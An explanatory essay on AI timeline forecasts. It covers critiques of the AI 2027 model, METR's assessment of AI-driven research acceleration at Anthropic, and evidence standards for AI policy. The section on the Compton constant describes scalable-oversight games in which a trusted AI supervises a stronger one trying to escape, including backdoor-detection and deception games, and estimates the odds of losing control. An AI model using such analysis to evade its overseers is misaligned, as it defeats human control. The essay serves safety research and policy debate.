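Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would delay the forecast by more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve, they delay Jurkovic's threshold only from month 29 to month 45. The simulation also varied the length of the first doubling, and if that takes 2.5 months, the low end of the forecast's range, every doubling happens within 25 months. The median moved further because more than half of the simulations used other curves, on which the starting point matters. The test therefore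 discredits the superexponential curve more than the whole forecast, but it shows that the curve's early dates hardly depended on what AI could already do.

As titotal acknowledged, a curve that eventually fails can still be a good approximation for a few years. But the authors had given no reason for choosing 10 percent and, unlike with most inputs, had attached no uncertainty to it. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months. At 15 percent, it would do so after 30 months.

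METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well, so no one could tell from the data which curve was right. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

### Differences between the write-up and the code

The write-up described fitting a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best people in 2026. The code instead used date ranges that the forecasters chose themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the fitted curve had "informed" these choices. titotal at first called the omission a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the ranges in a table elsewhere in the write-up. Readers could still easily have thought that the dates came from the data.

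The AI 2027 team had also publicized a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from their model. Its caption gave the reduction in time per doubling as 15 percent instead of 10, and the graph left out the two earliest data points, which fit the curve badly. Alexander had presented a version of the graph as AI 2027's prediction.

Another objection concerned how much AI was already speeding up AI research. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that progress in early 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3 to 30 percent. The backward run also gave a multiplier below 1 for 2022, which would mean that AI assistance was slowing research down at the time.

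In December 2025 the authors added a note about a bug in this part of the code. They had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus 1, but the program interpolated the multiplier itself. If the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value should be

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) ≈ 1.87

but the program calculated 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) ≈ 3.06. The bug changed the model's median by about nine months. The intended formula can never fall below 1, so the odd result for 2022 was a symptom of it. By running the model on years it was not built for, titotal had found a sign of the bug, but blamed a badly chosen equation.

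### What the authors conceded and defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent their model, and they dropped one argument for the superexponential curve because it counted against the curve, if it was valid at all. They also accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They had not looked closely at the objection about research speed, but the speedup seemed intuitively reasonable to them.

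They defended the superexponential curve itself by arguing that people need many new skills to go from one-day projects to ten-day ones, but probably few to go from 100-year projects to 1,000-year ones. In reply, titotal pointed out that the curve would take AI from projects of 1,000 working years to projects of 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump. The argument about skills gives some reason to expect doublings to become easier, but not by a steady 10 percent each time.

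The forecasters had a stronger case than titotal on the ceiling for RE-Bench scores. An unrestricted fit to the scores levels off at about 0.5, so titotal suggested, half-jokingly, that AI had nearly reached its limit. But reference solutions to the tasks already score 1.0, so it was reasonable to assume a higher ceiling.

The broader dispute was about what a forecast needs before people rely on it. The forecasters thought their model was the best available and that guessing at important factors was better than leaving them out for lack of data. The critic titotal argued that a model needs strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, called the objections excellent but disagreed with holding the forecast to a physicist's standard.

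Lifland's two model-based medians for a superhuman coder were 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be wrong. Refuting the model therefore removed only some of the support for his view. It removed more of the support for readers who had trusted the forecast because they thought it was a straightforward extrapolation of data.

Some people had changed their lives because of AI 2027, which titotal considered a mistake. A writer on AI governance answered that ignoring the forecast is also a bet, and that most people were doing too little about AI rather than too much. Saving less for retirement or starting a safety job early does little harm if AI progress turns out to be slow. This argument supports reversible precautions well, but drastic ones much less. It also assumes that powerful AI is plausible within a few decades, which titotal's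 critique had not ruled out.

### A better model and a later date

At the end of 2025 the group replaced its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, which was the part of the old model with the bug. Less of it came from new evidence about AI. The authors warned that many inputs were still intuitive guesses.

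Newspapers reported that the authors had postponed the end of humanity. Several compared the year the authors had earlier called most likely with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median for AI that equals top experts moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared its story with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on a test of fixing real software was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent.

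The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depended on how they combined them. Averaging all 15 gave 75 percent, but seven concerned computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category. It also mattered which curve counted as the forecast. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical 2027 run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review, had judged progress about a month behind the story in the autumn of 2025, but it covered only the earliest and easiest predictions.

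### Faster progress in 2026

The forecasts soon became shorter again. These are the authors' median dates for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human coding staff:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

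By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, and that disagreement about the superexponential curve can lead to vastly different dates. These points made up much of titotal's argument 14 months earlier. The update added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, and all three gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for each method and fed the results into the same larger model. They also graded the AI 2027 story again and put actual progress at about 70 to 90 percent of its pace, up from about 65 percent in February.

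Outsiders can check the simplest version of the new approach in a few minutes. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding 2 times as fast, that the extra speed (the multiple minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiple of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the coder arrives in May 2028. If AI instead made coding only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be about April 2030. Because the date depends so much on the present speedup, that speedup is worth measuring carefully.

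### The forecast of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The group calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now thought that AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

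The original model had serious flaws, but its most likely year was again close to its authors' best forecast. The new forecast rests on evidence that did not exist in 2025, so the match doesn't vindicate the model. Still, a reader who had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s because of the corrections would have moved away from what now looks likely. Lifland had added about a year and a half to the improved model's date for an automated coder, largely to allow for unknown mistakes, but the model turned out to be mistaken in the opposite direction.

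Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the fastest of the group's, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup by November. If someone had put 80 percent trust in the model and 20 percent in a rival view that gave the speedup a 40 percent chance, their trust in the model should fall to 0.032/(0.032 + 0.08), or about 29 percent. Yet one of the group's new forecasts still used the model, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for the AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. Discarding the other runs does not fix whatever caused the model's error, which the group had not yet identified.

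They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They said the modeling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions, and they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their note about the bug in the 2025 model appeared eight months after that model's publication. If a similar mistake took as long to surface this time, it would surface in July 2027, the date one of their extrapolations gives for the AI researcher's arrival.

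Outsiders responded within days. Cotra (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*: superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounded. This confirmation is weak because Cotra started from the same METR report and had comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that surpasses experts in everything. The second kind may need slow-to-collect data from other fields, and faster research at Anthropic is not evidence that this data can be collected sooner. This objection weakens the 35 to 65 percent forecast more than the forecast of an automated AI researcher in 2027.

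*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the AI 2027 curve with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the time horizons in AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. This gap is a strong reason not to treat horizons on tidy test tasks as a measure of everyday work. It weakens the November update less, because that update relied mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic, which had not released comparable data.

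Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz advised against both plans that need more time than a 2027 arrival would leave and plans that fail if AI takes longer. In June 2025 titotal, who was far more skeptical of short timelines, had also recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

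## Who can check AI companies' claims about risk, and should action wait?

The AI forecasts of November 2026 relied heavily on an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and most of the data behind that estimate belongs to the company. Staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to assess that pace. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

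Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, headcount, employees' use of AI and the computing power used for training. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for evaluations. Anthropic did, however, give METR free use of its AI, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

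### How much faster, and how much of it is AI?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places scores from many tests on a single scale. Since October 2025, index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

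That interval doesn't cover every choice of data and method. When METR varied those choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

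METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and 80 percent of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7, the figure behind the AI Futures Project's November forecast. The other estimates give very different results:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Pace from AI alone, at 80% of the speed-up |
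|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.52 |

The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the effect can compound, whereas a single good idea speeds up progress only once. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

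Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated how much more productive AI must have made researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that labor must be roughly ten times as productive.

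Anthropic's staff informally estimated their speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to this result. But the result depends on the square-root assumption. If labor counted for only a third of the process, it would have to become 8 to 27 times as productive to achieve the same steps, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The staff estimates are also weak evidence, because earlier METR research found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

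Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, had inferred from Anthropic's public figures in July that AI coding tools alone more than doubled its researchers' output. Kwa (2026) started from the company's statement that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Claude, the AI whose effect Kwa was trying to measure, had checked the mathematics, but no second person had.

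### What outsiders still can't recompute

METR reached level 3 of the five levels of checking on the trend in test scores, because it estimated the growth rates itself. It also compared the index with other internal measures, which goes part of the way to level 4. However, Anthropic supplied the scores, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it could easily have missed a mistake in how Anthropic ran its tests. Level 5 requires someone whose job is to try to disprove the conclusion. Nobody had that job, although METR listed several ways it might be wrong.

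People outside the company see much less of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are also missing. Readers therefore can't do even a full level 1 check on the cause of the acceleration.

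Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. METR had studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November subject was more sensitive because evidence of how a company speeds up its research also shows others how to do it.

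Outsiders have checked what they could. A LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in several ways (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The points fitted quite well if progress jumped once, when the large Mythos models arrived, and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier pace. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one, and the jump may not happen again. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can even argue that the pace didn't change after the jump. The data points against this reading come from models that outsiders can't test.

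Epoch AI separately checked whether AI capabilities in general had accelerated, and three of its four measures showed that they had. This supports the idea that progress has sped up, but it can't establish what AI contributed at Anthropic.

METR was less independent than the word "independent" suggests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no money, but it needs companies' permission to do this kind of work, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities,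 before METR had reached a conclusion on this.

These are reasons to want a second team more than reasons to reject the first team's findings. Another evaluator could study the data under the same confidentiality rules, without first seeing METR's conclusions. The data could stay secret, as the weapons codes did when two laboratories rechecked Castle Bravo. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

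### A warning threshold of two

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's 186-page August risk report. Anthropic had rated the danger from AI automating research as "low", though with less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning that the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

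In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, models cross that threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

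Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

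No available measurement could separate 1.97 from 2. Even METR's later estimate of 1.9, with an interval reaching up to 2.8, leaves roughly a 40 percent chance that the true pace was above 2, if the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. An early warning that requires proof that progress has passed the threshold will usually come too late. A reasonable rule would treat the threshold as crossed once the chance exceeds a level fixed in advance, such as 20 percent. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra believes that it already has.

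A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion without accepting its argument, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report. METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field.

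### The Compton constant

METR measured how quickly one company was approaching a possible danger. In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who had found a flaw in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider, proposed that anyone building superintelligence should first calculate its "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of it. His own estimate was 90 percent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He named the constant after Arthur Compton, the source of the disputed three-in-a-million figure for the first atomic test.

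Tegmark and three of his students developed the mathematics in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They imagined a trusted AI, the Guard, supervising a more capable one, Houdini, that tries to get past it. If the Guard succeeds, people can trust the stronger system and use it to supervise a still stronger one. Each contest works like a game between players with Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating at this game is G and Houdini's is H, then

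P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has to win at every step, so the chance of keeping control is the product of these probabilities.

Suppose the superintelligence is 800 points more capable than the best system people already trust. Suppose also that supervising is easier than escaping, so that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Dividing the climb into more steps makes each contest easier but adds contests that the Guard must win:

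| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

On these assumptions, four steps give the lowest chance of losing control, about 67 percent. Without the Guard's 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, with a 99 percent chance of losing control.

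To estimate the possible advantage, the team had language models play four games. When the most capable trusted system was 400 points behind, the estimated success rates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the deception game Mafia, 10 percent for catching backdoors in code and 9.4 percent for a wargame. The chance of failure therefore ranged from 48 to 91 percent. Tegmark's 90 percent matches only the two hardest games. Nobody knows which game, if any, resembles supervising a superintelligence.

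The figure also assumes that someone builds the superintelligence, that the system tries to escape, and that people rely on this form of supervision alone. If there were only a 30 percent chance that it would try, a 90 percent chance of escape would fall to 27 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that winning the early contests does not make later wins more likely. If the same unknown quality of the supervision method decided every contest, four steps with a 76 percent chance each could all succeed up to 76 percent of the time, instead of 33 percent.

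Tegmark's calculation is still a useful kind of forecast because critics can replace one input at a time. Someone who thinks 90 percent is far too high can choose a game that better represents supervision and rerun the calculation.

Tegmark hoped that a consensus figure calculated by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. The companies' estimates would be far from independent if they used the same framework and published research. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, four companies' estimates would provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The companies would also share an interest in a low number. It would be better for each company to publish its inputs and for a competitor or an outside team to recompute the result.

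### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Many people doubt that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI should influence governments. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that all three fail for this risk.

Forecasters can estimate a risk from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But the cases people propose for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory, as they do for asteroids, because physics connects the many small impacts on record to the rare large ones. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. Forecasters are left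 with personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting estimates as guesses that look like measurements. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record can't validate these guesses. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scored better.

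The figure of a trillion is so high because the two forecasters in the example predict different events, of every probability, so luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If both forecast the same events, and every event had a true probability below 1 percent, roughly a thousand events would be enough to tell them apart. A track record on rare events is therefore possible in principle. The more serious obstacle is that nobody has a thousand events that resemble human extinction.

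They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because worried people are more likely to study or forecast AI. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that happens, and conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of their range. That conclusion is mistaken, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 percent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 5.05 percent. The average is close to the upper end on a logarithmic scale, but it is just the probability those beliefs imply.

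The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open AI models, for example, would impose losses on companies and researchers, who could fairly ask for the reasoning behind a 10 percent estimate and expect more than forecasters' feeling that it is about right.

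This counts against expensive or coercive measures much more than against cheap ones, which can be worth taking even if the estimated risk is low. Ignoring the estimates in effect treats the risk as zero, and that assumption needs a defense too. Officials can also base their case on an explanation of how the harm could happen and on observed facts, such as METR's findings, instead of on a survey of opinions.

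### Policies that produce evidence

Policy researchers also disagree about how much evidence regulation needs. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research as a way to delay regulation.

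The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because both favor rules that make companies reveal more. Casper and his co-authors list 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying risks, and argue that these should come first. The value of information supports this order, because an outside evaluation doesn't require anyone to stop building a model, and its results can change a later decision about whether to stop. A government that demands strong evidence before requiring evaluations may never get that evidence, since companies hold most of it.

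Casper's position could turn evidence-gathering into another form of delay. Nobody should have to finish a ten-year research program before acting on a threat that might arrive in two years. A government can limit the risk of delay by deciding in advance what it will do if the evidence is not available by a certain date.

Few laws require outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission evaluate them itself or through independent experts. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice also commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. California's SB 53, also from 2025, was written to make large developers disclose the extent to which they had used outside evaluators,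 without requiring them to use any.

Chan and Huamani report that the US government has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has since given METR what it calls employee-like access, and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. These arrangements go further than most legal duties, but they are voluntary, so a company can end them when the findings become inconvenient. A useful law would give evaluators access that the company couldn't withdraw, and let a second team see whatever the first couldn't publish.

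### A limit that others can measure

Rules can also specify in advance which result should lead to action. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

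Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives every correct word 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. (Models really predict pieces of words, so companies would have to agree on how to count them.)

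Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or planning without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

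One advantage of perplexity for verification is that an evaluator with access to a model's probabilities could choose text the company had never seen and recompute perplexity on it, without interviewing anyone or learning how the company trained the model. By contrast, METR's estimate of the pace of progress required 11 weeks and a long series of past scores, and still left a range from 1.1 to 2.9.

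But a number that anyone can reproduce may still measure the wrong thing, as Eglen's rerun of the Imperial College epidemic model showed. Kaplan's objection is strong enough that perplexity should not be the only trigger. Companies could agree that a limit applies once a model passes either a perplexity threshold or a threshold score on difficult tasks that outside evaluators choose and keep secret. A company that used reinforcement learning to avoid passing the perplexity threshold would then probably reach the threshold score.
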